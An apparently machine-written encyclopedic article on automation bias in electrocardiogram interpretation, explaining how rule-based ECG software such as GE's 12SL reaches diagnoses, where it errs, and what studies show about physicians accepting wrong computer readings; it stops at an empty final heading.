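# Physicians accepting incorrect computer readings of electrocardiograms

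## How an ECG is recorded, read by computer and checked by a physician

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, usually ten seconds long. Physicians use it to look for heart attacks, abnormal rhythms and other conditions. Most ECG machines also run software that analyzes the recording and prints a diagnosis beside the tracing, such as "normal sinus rhythm" or "acute myocardial infarction". This diagnosis is called the computer reading. Some computer readings are wrong, and a physician who accepts one may treat a disease the patient does not have or send home a patient who needs treatment.

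Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021), in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, date the first attempt to read ECGs by computer to 1960. In the 1970s and 1980s, programs went from measuring the waves to naming diagnoses, according to the review *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*. According to De Bie, Martignani and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs in identifying arrhythmia*, machines that analyzed the ECG on the spot and printed the result on the same sheet also appeared in the 1980s, and the use of such programs then spread. (De Bie worked for a manufacturer of electrocardiographs.) *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms* estimates that around 300 million ECGs are now recorded worldwide each year. Software reads most of them immediately, according to Schläpfer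 and Wellens (2017), in *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms*.

### What the tracing shows

A standard ECG has 12 leads. Each lead is a view of the heart's electrical activity from one direction, rather than a wire. The machine derives six leads from four electrodes, one on each limb, and the other six from six electrodes across the chest. Each direction shows a different part of the heart best, so an abnormality in a few neighboring leads gives the physician a rough idea of where the problem is.

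Every normal heartbeat appears on an ECG as the same sequence of shapes. The P wave, a small rounded bump, appears first, as the electrical impulse spreads through the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex follows, a tall, narrow spike that marks the activation of the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and the body. The line then returns to its baseline for a short stretch, the ST segment, and rises into the T wave as the ventricles recover electrically. In sinus rhythm, the sinus node, the heart's natural pacemaker, sets the pace, and a P wave precedes each QRS complex by a steady interval.

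In atrial fibrillation the atria fire chaotically. On the ECG, a fine, uneven ripple replaces the P waves, and the QRS complexes come at intervals with no pattern. The diagnosis matters because the rhythm raises the risk of stroke, and physicians often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but increase the risk of bleeding. Atrial flutter is a related but more regular rhythm. An impulse circles the atrium about 300 times a minute, producing a regular sawtooth on the ECG. The ventricles typically respond to every second or every fourth wave, so the pulse can be perfectly even. Studies of computer readings often count the two rhythms together. Both can be hard to see on an ECG. Katoh and colleagues describe ripples too faint to register and ripples so coarse that the software probably mistook them for P waves.

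ST elevation means that the ST segment sits above the baseline. In a patient with chest pain, it can indicate a blocked coronary artery. When the elevation exceeds set thresholds (one millimeter on the paper in most leads) in at least two neighboring leads, physicians call the heart attack a STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction) and try to open the artery as fast as they can. But an artery can be blocked without the segment rising to the threshold, which is one form of what some cardiologists call occlusion myocardial infarction, and many healthy young people have slightly raised ST segments all their lives. One of the cases that Katoh and colleagues collected was a 37-year-old man with no symptoms who had an ECG at a workplace checkup. The computer read it as "acute myocardial infarction, anterior wall".

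### From the electrodes to the confirmed report

Suppose a woman of 68 comes to an emergency department with palpitations and a tight chest. A technician attaches the electrodes and enters her age and sex. According to EMOttawa, an emergency medicine blog, the machine gets no other information about her, such as her symptoms, history or examination findings. If she shivers or the technician swaps two electrodes, the resulting error in the recording carries through to every later step.

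The machine converts the signal to numbers, filters out noise and measures the heart rate and the length of each wave and interval. The manufacturer's program then interprets these measurements, in most machines by applying criteria that people wrote. In a simple example from *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, the program reports first-degree heart block if the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, exceeds 200 milliseconds. The machine prints the tracing, the measurements and the computer reading almost immediately.

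The ECG goes to the physician who ordered it and is treating the patient, with the computer's reading already on the page. This physician may be a specialist in emergency medicine or a resident a few months out of medical school. For adults with chest pain, the American Heart Association recommends that a physician interpret the ECG within 10 minutes (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023, *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG*).

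A cardiologist later overreads the ECG. In overreading, a physician reviews the computer reading, confirms or corrects it, and signs the final report. The delay depends on the hospital. In the hospital described in *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks*, a cardiologist or cardiology resident overreads every ECG from the other departments within 24 hours, or sooner if a colleague asks. De Bie and colleagues write that electronic workflows have separated the recording of ECGs from their central assessment by cardiologists, and that the confirmed report is often delayed. They asked cardiologists which ECGs a technician should show to a clinician immediately, and told them that the rest might wait several hours before any physician saw them.

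The gap between ten minutes and 24 hours means that treatment can begin before the overreading. For a suspected heart attack it has to, because heart muscle dies while the artery stays blocked. A suspected rhythm disturbance is less urgent, but the ordering physician can still prescribe an anticoagulant and discharge the patient the same afternoon. If the cardiologist then crosses out "atrial fibrillation", the correction goes into the patient's record, and someone has to notice it and call the patient. De Bie and colleagues write that less experienced physicians increasingly interpret ECGs themselves and rely more heavily on the computer, a use the manufacturers did not intend.

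Overreaders often change the computer's report. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) compared the computer's preliminary report with the physician's final one for 159,630 ECGs recorded at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles from 2011 to 2023. Physicians had changed 31.3% of the reports. The share fell from 42.2% in 2011 and 2012 to 18.4% in 2023, as newer versions of the software came into use. These percentages are not error rates, because the study counted any difference in the text, and a reworded phrase counted as much as a withdrawn diagnosis of heart attack. An unchanged report doesn't prove that the computer was right either, because the overreader started from the computer's reading.

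### How well physicians read ECGs without help

Few physicians come close to reading every ECG correctly, so the computer's reading can be useful to them. The 2020 meta-analysis *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations*, by Cook, Oh and Pusic, combined 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. Pooled accuracy was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practicing physicians and 75% for cardiologists. According to the summary in NEJM Journal Watch, the cardiologist group included cardiology fellows, who are still in training. Some of the studies tested courses in ECG reading, which improved accuracy, but the median afterwards was only 67%.

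These percentages depend heavily on which ECGs the investigators chose, so they are not fixed properties of residents or cardiologists. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* that accuracy in the individual studies ranged from 4% to 95%. Their own study used 50 difficult tracings, many with atypical features, from patients on a cardiology ward in Tianjin. Nineteen doctors read them without any clinical information and averaged 30% accuracy. The five cardiologists averaged 47% and the 14 trainees 24%. All of these doctors would presumably have done far better on an ordinary day's ECGs, most of which are normal or nearly so.

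Physicians reading ECGs under test conditions also lack the patient's history, which they would have at the bedside. Guo and colleagues cite an older experiment in which three cardiologists read 52 ECGs blind and, three weeks later, read them again with the patients' histories. The diagnosis changed for 14% of the tracings. Some of those changes may be due to inconsistency, since physicians don't always read the same ECG the same way, but knowing the patient clearly can matter. Besides the tracing, the computer has only the patient's age and sex.

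Every accuracy figure depends on a reference standard, the diagnosis that the study treats as true. For ECGs this is usually the judgment of one or more experts. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review, found substantial disagreement among cardiologists. In the study by De Bie and colleagues, three experienced cardiologists checked the same ECGs for signs of an acute heart problem, and the number they wanted a clinician to see promptly differed by up to a factor of two. For a suspected heart attack, investigators can avoid this problem by using a coronary angiogram, an X-ray film of the heart's arteries that shows whether one is blocked. The 2003 review also found that misread ECGs seldom led to harm, so error rates from a study without patients don't show how often patients would be harmed.

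A resident who misreads four in ten test ECGs has good reason to consult the computer reading, but it becomes a problem when the resident does so instead of looking at the tracing.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of examining the evidence oneself. Most research on it comes from aviation and industrial control rooms, and it distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a false finding that the machine reports, as when a physician sees "atrial fibrillation" above a tracing with clear P waves and prescribes an anticoagulant. In an omission error, a person misses a true problem because the machine did not report it. In one such case, collected by Katoh and colleagues, a 71-year-old man had atrial fibrillation that was plainly visible on his ECG. The computer reading instead listed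 a milder conduction delay and a slightly irregular sinus rhythm, and the clinic told him to come back in a year.

Skitka produced both errors in a laboratory experiment, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a simple computer simulation in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. On the six events where the aid stayed silent, the students who had it missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for the students without it. On six other events the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed it. The group with the aid still scored better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses against 84,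 because the aid was right most of the time. Any proposal to switch off the computer reading of ECGs has to take this kind of result into account.

Something similar happens with medical software. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students in their last two years invented patients, each with one dangerous prescription. With no alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, the students missed the danger in 78% of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 64%, although they could open a reliable drug reference with one click and had been instructed to check it. Because both errors occurred in the same scenario, the false alert may have distracted students from the dangerous drug and inflated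 the 78% figure. Neither experiment involved an ECG. The nearest equivalent measure in ECG studies is the acceptance rate, the share of wrong computer readings that a physician adopts or leaves uncorrected.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

How far a physician should trust a computer reading depends as much on the patients as on the program. The program's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. But a physician reading a printout that says "atrial fibrillation" needs to know how likely the patient is to have it. This is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

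A hypothetical program detects atrial fibrillation with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It reads ECGs from 10,000 patients at a cardiology clinic, where 10% have atrial fibrillation, and from 10,000 people at a screening event, where 1% do.

| | Clinic (10% have it) | Screening (1% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| People with atrial fibrillation | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct positive readings | 900 | 90 |
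| People without it | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False positive readings | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 900 of 990, or 91% | 90 of 189, or 48% |
| Negative predictive value | 8,910 of 9,010, or 98.9% | 9,801 of 9,811, or 99.9% |

The software is identical in both columns. At the clinic a physician who believes every "atrial fibrillation" is wrong about one time in eleven, and at the screening event slightly more often than not. In general, for a condition with prevalence *p*,

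positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator, the false alarms among healthy people, is much larger than the first. The number of missed cases falls as *p* falls, so the program misses 100 people at the clinic but only ten at the screening event.

The records that Katoh and colleagues gathered in Japan fit this pattern. Among 50,000 consecutive ECGs from medical checkups, overreaders judged 1,108 computer readings inappropriate. Of these, 54 concerned atrial fibrillation, and in most of the 54 the computer had falsely reported it. At a cardiology outpatient clinic, where atrial fibrillation is far more common, the computer had missed it in 51 of 272 consecutive wrong readings.

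## How rule-based programs reach a diagnosis and where they go wrong

A rule-based program measures the waves of an ECG and applies criteria that people wrote in advance. According to Kors (1992), ECG programs generally have a measurement part and an interpretation part, and an error in either can produce a wrong diagnosis. Outsiders often cannot tell which part failed because, as Katoh and colleagues complain, manufacturers keep many of their rules secret. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) is an exception, giving the rules of the 12SL program down to thresholds in microvolts. GE introduced 12SL in 1980. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's account of its own research (2005), at least half of American hospitals and cardiologists were using GE's ECG system. The thresholds below are GE's, and other manufacturers may use different ones.

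### From the raw signal to a typical beat

The machine measures the voltage in each lead at least 500 times a second for ten seconds. Besides the heartbeat, the electrodes pick up hum from the mains supply, slow drift from breathing or sweating, and rapid jitter from trembling muscles. Filters remove signals that cannot have come from the heart. The hum is easy to subtract because it is a steady wave at 50 or 60 cycles per second. Drift is harder to remove because a simple filter that corrects the baseline as the signal arrives overshoots after a tall QRS complex and displaces the ST segment. GE Healthcare cites an emergency department study in which such a filter altered 93% of continuous rhythm strips in ways a reader could mistake for a heart problem needing urgent treatment. For the 12-lead report, GE's 12SL program runs its filter over the whole ten seconds forwards and then backwards,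 which cancels the displacement.

Muscle tremor and moving electrodes produce artifact at the same frequencies as the QRS complex, so no filter can remove all of it without also shrinking the complex. Many hospitals accept that loss and filter out everything above 40 cycles per second from the printed tracing. But the 12SL program analyzes frequencies up to 150 cycles per second, whatever the print setting. A physician can therefore see a clean tracing beside a computer reading that is based on a noisier signal.

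The program then finds the heartbeats. It combines the filtered signals from all 12 leads and counts a QRS complex wherever the total crosses a threshold. For the next 200 milliseconds it raises the threshold, to avoid counting the T wave as another beat. McLaren (2022), in a review of ten misread ECGs for emergency physicians, warns that unusually tall T waves can still be counted as beats, doubling the printed heart rate. GE's guide calls beat detection vital because a mistake here makes every later step wrong.

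Pacemakers can cause errors at this stage. A pacemaker stimulates the heart with a brief electrical pulse, which appears on the ECG as a narrow spike. The program has to find these spikes and exclude them, or it may count them as beats. Older pacemakers produced large spikes, but those from modern devices are often too small to see. They can also last as little as a fifth of a millisecond, while a program working at 500 samples a second gets a new voltage only every two milliseconds. If the program misses the spike, it has to classify the beat by its shape alone. A beat that starts at a pacing wire in a ventricle spreads slowly and produces a wide QRS complex, much like that of bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's own conducting fibers. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) show the ECG of a 69-year-old man with a pacemaker,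 which the computer read as complete left bundle branch block with a suspected left atrial rhythm.

Next, 12SL sorts the beats by shape. It stores the first QRS complex as a template, slides each later one over it, and starts a new group when the shapes don't match. Extra beats that begin in the ventricles are wider than normal ones and usually end up in a group of their own. The program picks the group that best represents normal conduction, which need not be the largest but must contain at least three beats. It aligns those beats and takes the median voltage at each instant, which produces one clean, typical beat for each lead. Outliers affect the median less than the average. In an example from GE's guide, five voltages of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 have a median of 10 but an average of 26, because one outlier, perhaps from a twitch of the arm, pulls the average up.

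### Marking and measuring the waves

The program marks where each wave starts and ends on this typical beat. It first marks the start of the QRS complex, where the slope changes most sharply, then the end of the QRS complex, the end of the T wave and finally the P wave. It measures each interval from the earliest start in any lead to the latest end in any lead. Katoh and colleagues found frequent errors at the start of the P wave and the end of the T wave, where the line slopes gently and has no obvious corner.

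In one of McLaren's cases, an 80-year-old patient had two ECGs 30 seconds apart after a fall. The computer gave a corrected QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, adjusted for heart rate) of 616 milliseconds on one and 493 on the other. The higher figure would have called for immediate treatment to prevent a dangerous rhythm, but it was wrong because the program had included a U wave, a small extra bump that sometimes follows the T wave.

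P waves are the hardest to find because they are small, sometimes flat, and may coincide with a T wave. A P wave also disappears from the typical beat if it doesn't keep a constant distance from the QRS complex, so 12SL goes back to the full recording. It subtracts the typical QRS complex and T wave from each beat in two leads and searches what is left for atrial activity, then searches again with a lower threshold where a P wave seems to be missing. Katoh and colleagues still call P-wave recognition a primary factor in diagnostic accuracy. They describe a 50-year-old woman who saw her family physician about dizziness. She had complete heart block, with her ventricles beating 35 times a minute, independently of her atria. The computer reading was "first degree atrio-ventricular block with bradycardia", a slow pulse with a usually harmless delay between the atrial and ventricular beats. She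 later received a pacemaker. Katoh and colleagues suspect the program misplaced the P waves and so failed to detect that they had no fixed relation to the QRS complexes.

### Applying the criteria

12SL determines the rhythm before it examines the shapes of the waves. It first tests for a paced rhythm, atrial flutter, an unusual atrial rhythm, sinus rhythm and a rhythm that starts at the junction between atria and ventricles. It tests for atrial fibrillation only if it finds none of these. The main test requires that the program has found no regular atrial rhythm and that the intervals between beats vary without a pattern over a range of more than 15% of their average. At 75 beats a minute, the average interval is 800 milliseconds, so the range has to exceed 120 milliseconds. If the program misses the P waves in a somewhat irregular rhythm, it can therefore report atrial fibrillation when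 there is none.

Premature beats can mislead the rhythm rules even when the program identifies them correctly. A pause normally follows a premature beat from the ventricles. For a 57-year-old man in the study by Kraik and colleagues, the program identified the premature beats but attributed the pauses to second-degree heart block, a condition in which some impulses from the atria fail to reach the ventricles.

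Misreading the rhythm can also cause a program to misread the shapes of the waves. McLaren describes a 75-year-old with weakness and a pulse of 35 who had atrial flutter. The program labeled the rhythm sinus bradycardia (a slow sinus rhythm). It also reported a poor blood supply to the lower wall of the heart, because the flutter waves had altered the line where the ST segment and T wave should be.

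The criteria for ST elevation show how the program works with numbers. Suppose a patient with chest pain has a heart rate of 75 beats per minute and QRS complexes of ordinary height and width. The program takes the voltage at the start of the QRS complex as zero. It then measures the ST segment at the end of the complex and again one-sixteenth of a beat later, which is 50 milliseconds at this rate. On standard paper, 100 microvolts equal one millimeter in height.

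| Lead | End of QRS complex (µV) | 50 ms later (µV) |
|---|---|---|
| II | 120 | 130 |
| III | 170 | 190 |
| aVF | 145 | 160 |
| aVL | −110 | −125 |

Leads II, III and aVF are adjacent and show the lower, or inferior, wall of the heart. In each lead, the program compares the smaller of the two values with a limit, which is 100 microvolts in the limb leads and generally 200 in the chest leads. All three exceed it. For a reading of inferior injury, GE's rule requires elevation in lead II or aVF and some supporting evidence, such as a depressed ST segment elsewhere. A blocked artery that raises the segment in some leads often lowers it in those facing the other way. Lead aVL is 110 microvolts below zero, which meets this condition, so the program prints "ST elevation, consider inferior injury or acute infarct". For similar elevation without the depression, it can print a vaguer statement that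 lists early repolarization (a harmless variant), pericarditis (an inflammation around the heart) and injury as possibilities.

If leftover drift lowers the inferior leads by 50 microvolts, half a millimeter on the paper, lead II falls to 70 microvolts and aVF to 95. Lead III is still above the limit, but GE's inferior rule doesn't count it, so the warning disappears. A cardiologist looking at the two tracings would probably see almost no difference.

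The limits also change. Daya's *Most Important Test*, published by the manufacturer Philips, describes how the company revised its program after the American Heart Association and other societies issued new recommendations. The older standard required two millimeters of elevation in leads V1 to V3 and one millimeter elsewhere. Two machines of different ages can therefore give different readings of the same heartbeat, even when each applies its own rules correctly.

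### Old heart attacks and the choice of words

A healed heart attack can leave a scar, which often shows as a Q wave, a downward stroke at the start of the QRS complex. In 12SL, a Q wave longer than 30 milliseconds in lead V2 is enough for "cannot rule out septal infarct", the septum being the wall between the ventricles. The program can print the same words with no Q wave in V1 if the upward stroke in V2 is very small and clearly smaller than the one in V1. Small upward strokes there can also occur in healthy people or result from swapped chest electrodes, which GE's guide calls a common cause of false infarct readings. The guide also cites a study of 60 heart patients in which moving a chest electrode by more than two centimeters visibly changed the waves.

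False readings of infarction were the largest group of errors in the Japanese checkup ECGs, at 29.3% of the 1,108 inappropriate readings. Overlooked changes in the ST segment and T wave made up another 13.6%. Katoh and colleagues suggest that developers set some criteria broadly because they fear missing a serious disease more than raising a false alarm. That choice is reasonable if a physician will check the program's output, but less so if the physician accepts it without checking.

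Qualifying words indicate the program's level of confidence in a diagnosis. Depending on how many criteria an ECG meets, 12SL prints "cannot rule out anterior infarction", "possible anterior infarction" or "anterior infarction". It labels an infarct "possibly acute" if it also finds an injury pattern in the same region, and "age undetermined" otherwise. "Possibly acute" triggers an additional line in asterisks, "Acute MI / STEMI". A hospital can also turn on what GE calls screening criteria, which suppress many of the weaker statements, including those that begin with "cannot rule out" or "possible". The same program can therefore report a suspected infarct at one hospital and omit it at another, even for the same ECG.

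Finally, the program grades the whole ECG by its most serious statement, so one overcautious criterion is enough to make the overall grade abnormal. In GE's example, a slow sinus rhythm and frequent extra beats would by themselves leave the ECG below the "abnormal" grade, but a statement of left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened left ventricle) changes the grade to "Abnormal ECG".

These qualifying words make errors hard to count, because a statement like "Cannot rule out septal infarct" is literally true of many healthy people. Landelius and Nordgren separated two kinds of disagreement in *Evaluation of a Computer Programme for Interpretation of 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, an early test of a Belgian program on 493 hospital ECGs. Experienced readers essentially agreed with the computer on 83.5% of the ECGs. They disagreed to a clinically significant degree on 6.0% because they used different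 criteria from the program, and on 10.5% because the program had made an error. Most later studies combine these two kinds of disagreement.

### What the older accuracy studies found

*The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 ECGs. The reference standard was unusually strong because each diagnosis was made from clinical evidence independent of the ECG. The ECGs came from 382 controls and from patients with a thickened ventricle, a past or present heart attack, or both. The programs correctly identified a median of 91.3% of the controls, compared with 96.0% for the cardiologists. The programs were also less sensitive than the cardiologists for every disorder.

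| Disorder | Median sensitivity, programs | Median sensitivity, cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Right ventricular hypertrophy | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Anterior heart attack | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Inferior heart attack | 58.8% | 71.7% |

The cardiologists also missed much of what the programs missed, because an ECG doesn't always show a thickened ventricle or an old scar. Total accuracy was 69.7% for the programs and 76.3% for the cardiologists, though the best programs came close to the best cardiologists. These totals are a poor guide to accuracy in routine practice, since more than two-thirds of the patients had one of the diseases. The study also didn't examine rhythm, where many of the errors described above arise.

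Poon, Okin and Kligfield tested the rhythm readings of 12SL, in its then-newest version, on 4,297 consecutive ECGs at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell. One of two cardiologists checked each computer reading, and the other reviewed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. They found that 13.2% of the rhythm statements needed revision. The 343 patients with pacemakers, 8% of the sample, accounted for 45.7% of the wrong statements, and three-quarters of their readings were wrong. Without these patients, 7.8% of the statements needed revision. The program called 10% of rhythms other than normal sinus rhythm normal. As with any overreading, the method probably understates the program's errors somewhat, and here a second cardiologist looked only when the first had disagreed with the program.

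*Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm* (Shah and Rubin, 2007) compared computer readings of 2,112 randomly selected ECGs with a reference standard supplied by two expert overreaders. The computer identified the rhythm correctly in 88.0% of the ECGs. It was right in 95.0% of the 1,753 ECGs with sinus rhythm, but in only 53.5% of the 359 with any other rhythm. Of the 254 readings that misread the rhythm, 137 contained another major error. This is what one would expect from programs that use the rhythm to decide how to interpret everything else.

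### Why one accuracy figure misleads

The program's 88.0% accuracy partly reflects how easy most of the ECGs were, since 83% of them showed sinus rhythm. Labeling every ECG "sinus rhythm" would have been right 83% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the program, and would have missed every abnormal rhythm.

The overall figure also changes with the patients. If *s* is the share of ECGs with sinus rhythm, then

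overall accuracy = *s* × 95.0% + (1 − *s*) × 53.5%.

With *s* at 83%, this gives the 88% that Shah and Rubin found. The same program would score 94% at a workplace checkup where 98% of people are in sinus rhythm, and 78% on a ward where only 60% are. The calculation assumes that the program performs equally well within each group in every setting, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but it shows how much the overall score can vary without any change in the software.

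Shah and Rubin's predictive values are more useful to a physician reading a printout. A printed reading of sinus rhythm was correct 93.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for any other rhythm.

### Newer software and the 39% figure

The three larger studies are out of date, because they tested software from 2007 or earlier and manufacturers have changed their programs since. After Poon and colleagues' findings, for example, GE developed a separate channel that samples the signal 75,000 times a second to detect pacemaker spikes. According to GE's guide, the channel detected pacing with a sensitivity above 99% and no false positives in a 2010 evaluation. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians edited fewer reports as newer versions came into use.

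In a study published in 2025, Kraik and colleagues used a Spacelabs machine to record ECGs from 526 adults with various cardiovascular complaints. They judged 39.5% of the computer readings incorrect, which looks alarming against this background. Specially trained medical students read the ECGs first. Two cardiologists, who did not see the computer readings, then checked the students' interpretations and settled differences by consensus.

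The paper reports 319 correct and 208 incorrect readings, a total of 527, although there were only 526 patients. Its breakdown of error types covers only 193 misread ECGs and doesn't explain why the other 15 are missing. Of the 193, 112 contained a missed abnormality and 111 a false one, so at least 30 contained both. These discrepancies don't change the overall error rate much, since 193 of 526 would still be 37%.

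The percentages for particular errors are more misleading. The machine falsely reported signs of ischemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, on 31 ECGs. The paper's discussion describes this as 16% of patients, but it is 16% of the 193 misread ECGs and about 6% of all 526 patients. The 43 ECGs with missed ischemia are 22% of the misread ones and 8% of the total. None of these percentages is a false positive rate or a sensitivity, because calculating those would require knowing how many patients had signs of ischemia.

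Kraik and colleagues also defined errors broadly. Their categories include heart attacks and atrial fibrillation, but also a slow pulse, single extra beats, a mild conduction delay, unusually high or low voltages and the heart's electrical axis (the average direction in which the impulse travels). A reading could therefore count as incorrect for getting the axis wrong as well as for missing a heart attack. The 39.5% is the share of readings that differed from a careful human report in at least one category. The study didn't measure how many would have led a physician to treat the wrong disease.

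The rate of inappropriate readings in the Japanese checkups was only 2.2%, about one-eighteenth of the Polish rate. Software is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. The Polish patients had complaints, and more than half had high blood pressure. Their cardiologists did not see the computer reading, whereas the Japanese overreaders were reviewing it and may have let small errors pass. The Polish error rate was also higher in patients aged 60 or over (46%) than in younger ones (32%), presumably because older hearts have more abnormalities for the program to misread.

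The Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research's review, *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*, concluded that the best programs may be as accurate as people at recognizing a normal ECG. Errors are concentrated in patients with pacemakers, unusual rhythms or several abnormalities at once. A physician who has seen the computer read hundreds of normal ECGs correctly has learned little about how well it will read these patients' ECGs.

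## Experiments that show readers wrong computer statements

Hospital records show how often physicians change a computer reading, but not what they would have written without one. A cardiologist who leaves a wrong diagnosis in place may have deferred to the computer, or may have studied the tracing and made the same mistake. Even the large comparison by Chiu and colleagues can't separate the two. An experiment can, because the investigators decide who sees the computer reading and who sees only the tracing.

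Four such experiments, published between 1995 and 2017, tested 205 physicians in all. Some worked in primary care, and the rest were residents or fellows. None was a fully trained cardiologist.

### The same tracing with and without a reading

In the simplest design, investigators randomly assign physicians to two groups and give both the same ECGs, but include the computer reading on only one group's copies. Suppose the program has mistaken a sinus rhythm with extra beats for atrial fibrillation. Some physicians who see only the tracing will make the same mistake. If clearly more of the physicians who also see the computer reading make it, the reading probably caused the difference. The weakness of this design is that chance may put better ECG readers in one group. With 20 physicians in each, one or two unusually good ones can shift the result.

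A crossover design reduces that problem, because each physician reads ECGs both with and without computer readings. But a physician who reads the same tracing twice may remember it. To avoid this, researchers can prepare two sets of ECGs of equal difficulty. Half the physicians read set A without computer readings and set B with them, and the other half do the opposite, so each tracing is read under both conditions but no physician sees it twice. Alternatively, researchers can reuse the same tracings after a few weeks and reverse the order of the two conditions for half the physicians.

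The investigators also need wrong readings. They can use mistakes that a program has made, which are realistic but scarce and tend to occur on tracings that also mislead people. Or they can write false diagnoses themselves, which gives them as many wrong readings as they want, on any tracing, but may include mistakes that no program would make.

### Wrong rhythms that physicians left uncorrected

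The earliest of the four experiments took place in and around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, recruited 40 family physicians and general internists from outpatient clinics. Each physician read ten short written cases taken from real patient visits, each with an ECG, and gave a diagnosis. Half received the ECGs with computer readings and half the same ECGs without them.

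Physicians who had the computer readings spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG. They were also more likely to agree with the computer's diagnosis, even when it was wrong. A correct reading can save a physician some work, so the shorter time does not prove carelessness. But an ECG with a wrong reading needs at least as much scrutiny as one with no reading, and a physician who is working faster is less likely to give it that.

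Two of the ten ECGs had a wrong computer reading of the rhythm. According to Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, only 24% of the physicians corrected one reading and 10% corrected the other. In a group of about 20, that is five physicians for one reading and two for the other. The acceptance rates, 76% and 90%, are the highest in the four experiments.

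These rates come from just two tracings, which may have been unusually hard. A physician can also leave a wrong rhythm uncorrected without trusting the computer. Someone who can't tell atrial fibrillation from a run of extra beats would have made the same mistake on a tracing with no computer reading. Measuring the computer's influence requires knowing how often physicians make the error on such tracings.

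### How much of the agreement the computer causes

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) measured both rates in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* by having 30 internal medicine residents read 23 ECGs. Lindow and colleagues describe the study as a crossover with two sets of equally difficult tracings. Two cardiologists read the ECGs and decided where the computer was right, so the wrong readings were errors the program had actually made.

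The residents agreed with a wrong computer reading 67.7% of the time when they saw it, and made the same wrong diagnosis 34.6% of the time when they did not. The difference of 33.1 percentage points is the excess agreement caused by seeing the reading.

It helps to convert these rates to 1,000 judgments on findings that the computer got wrong.

| | Make the computer's error | Avoid it |
|---|---|---|
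| Without the computer reading | 346 | 654 |
| With the computer reading | 677 | 323 |

Showing the wrong reading produced 331 additional errors. These could only come from the 654 judgments that would otherwise have avoided the error, so the computer spoiled about half of them (331 of 654, or 51%). If *a* is the rate of agreement with the reading shown and *b* the rate without it, the calculation is

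share of otherwise error-free judgments lost = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

"Error-free" here means free of the computer's particular error; the resident may have made a different one. The result is also a net figure. A few residents may have been about to make the computer's mistake themselves, but rejected it when they saw it in print and looked again. If so, the wrong reading caused the error in more than 331 judgments and prevented it in some others.

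About half of the agreement in this experiment would have occurred without the computer's reading. Taking the 67.7% acceptance rate to mean that the computer misled two residents in three therefore overstates its influence roughly twofold. The same caution applies to the 76% and 90% in the experiment by Hillson and colleagues. Residents probably shared so many of the program's errors because the same features mislead both; a flat P wave, for example, is hard to find by eye or by software.

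The effect on accuracy was smaller and less certain. Residents were correct on 56.7% of these items without the wrong reading and 48.3% with it. The p-value was 0.131, meaning that if wrong readings had no effect on accuracy, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 13 of 100 such experiments. The usual threshold is five in 100, so the fall was not statistically significant. Lindow and colleagues cite the fall without the p-value, which makes it look more certain than it was.

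Agreement with the error rose by 33 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only eight. The scoring must explain part of this difference. With the wrong readings shown, 67.7% agreement and 48.3% accuracy add up to 116%, so they cannot be shares of the same set of answers. An ECG can have several findings, and a resident who accepts a wrong statement about one may still get another right.

A resident who would have misread the electrocardiogram anyway also loses no accuracy by adopting the computer's mistake instead of making a different one. But the different mistake can still matter to the patient. A resident who would have wrongly reported harmless extra beats might order no treatment, while one who copies "atrial fibrillation" might prescribe an anticoagulant.

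### Treatment can change when the interpretation does not

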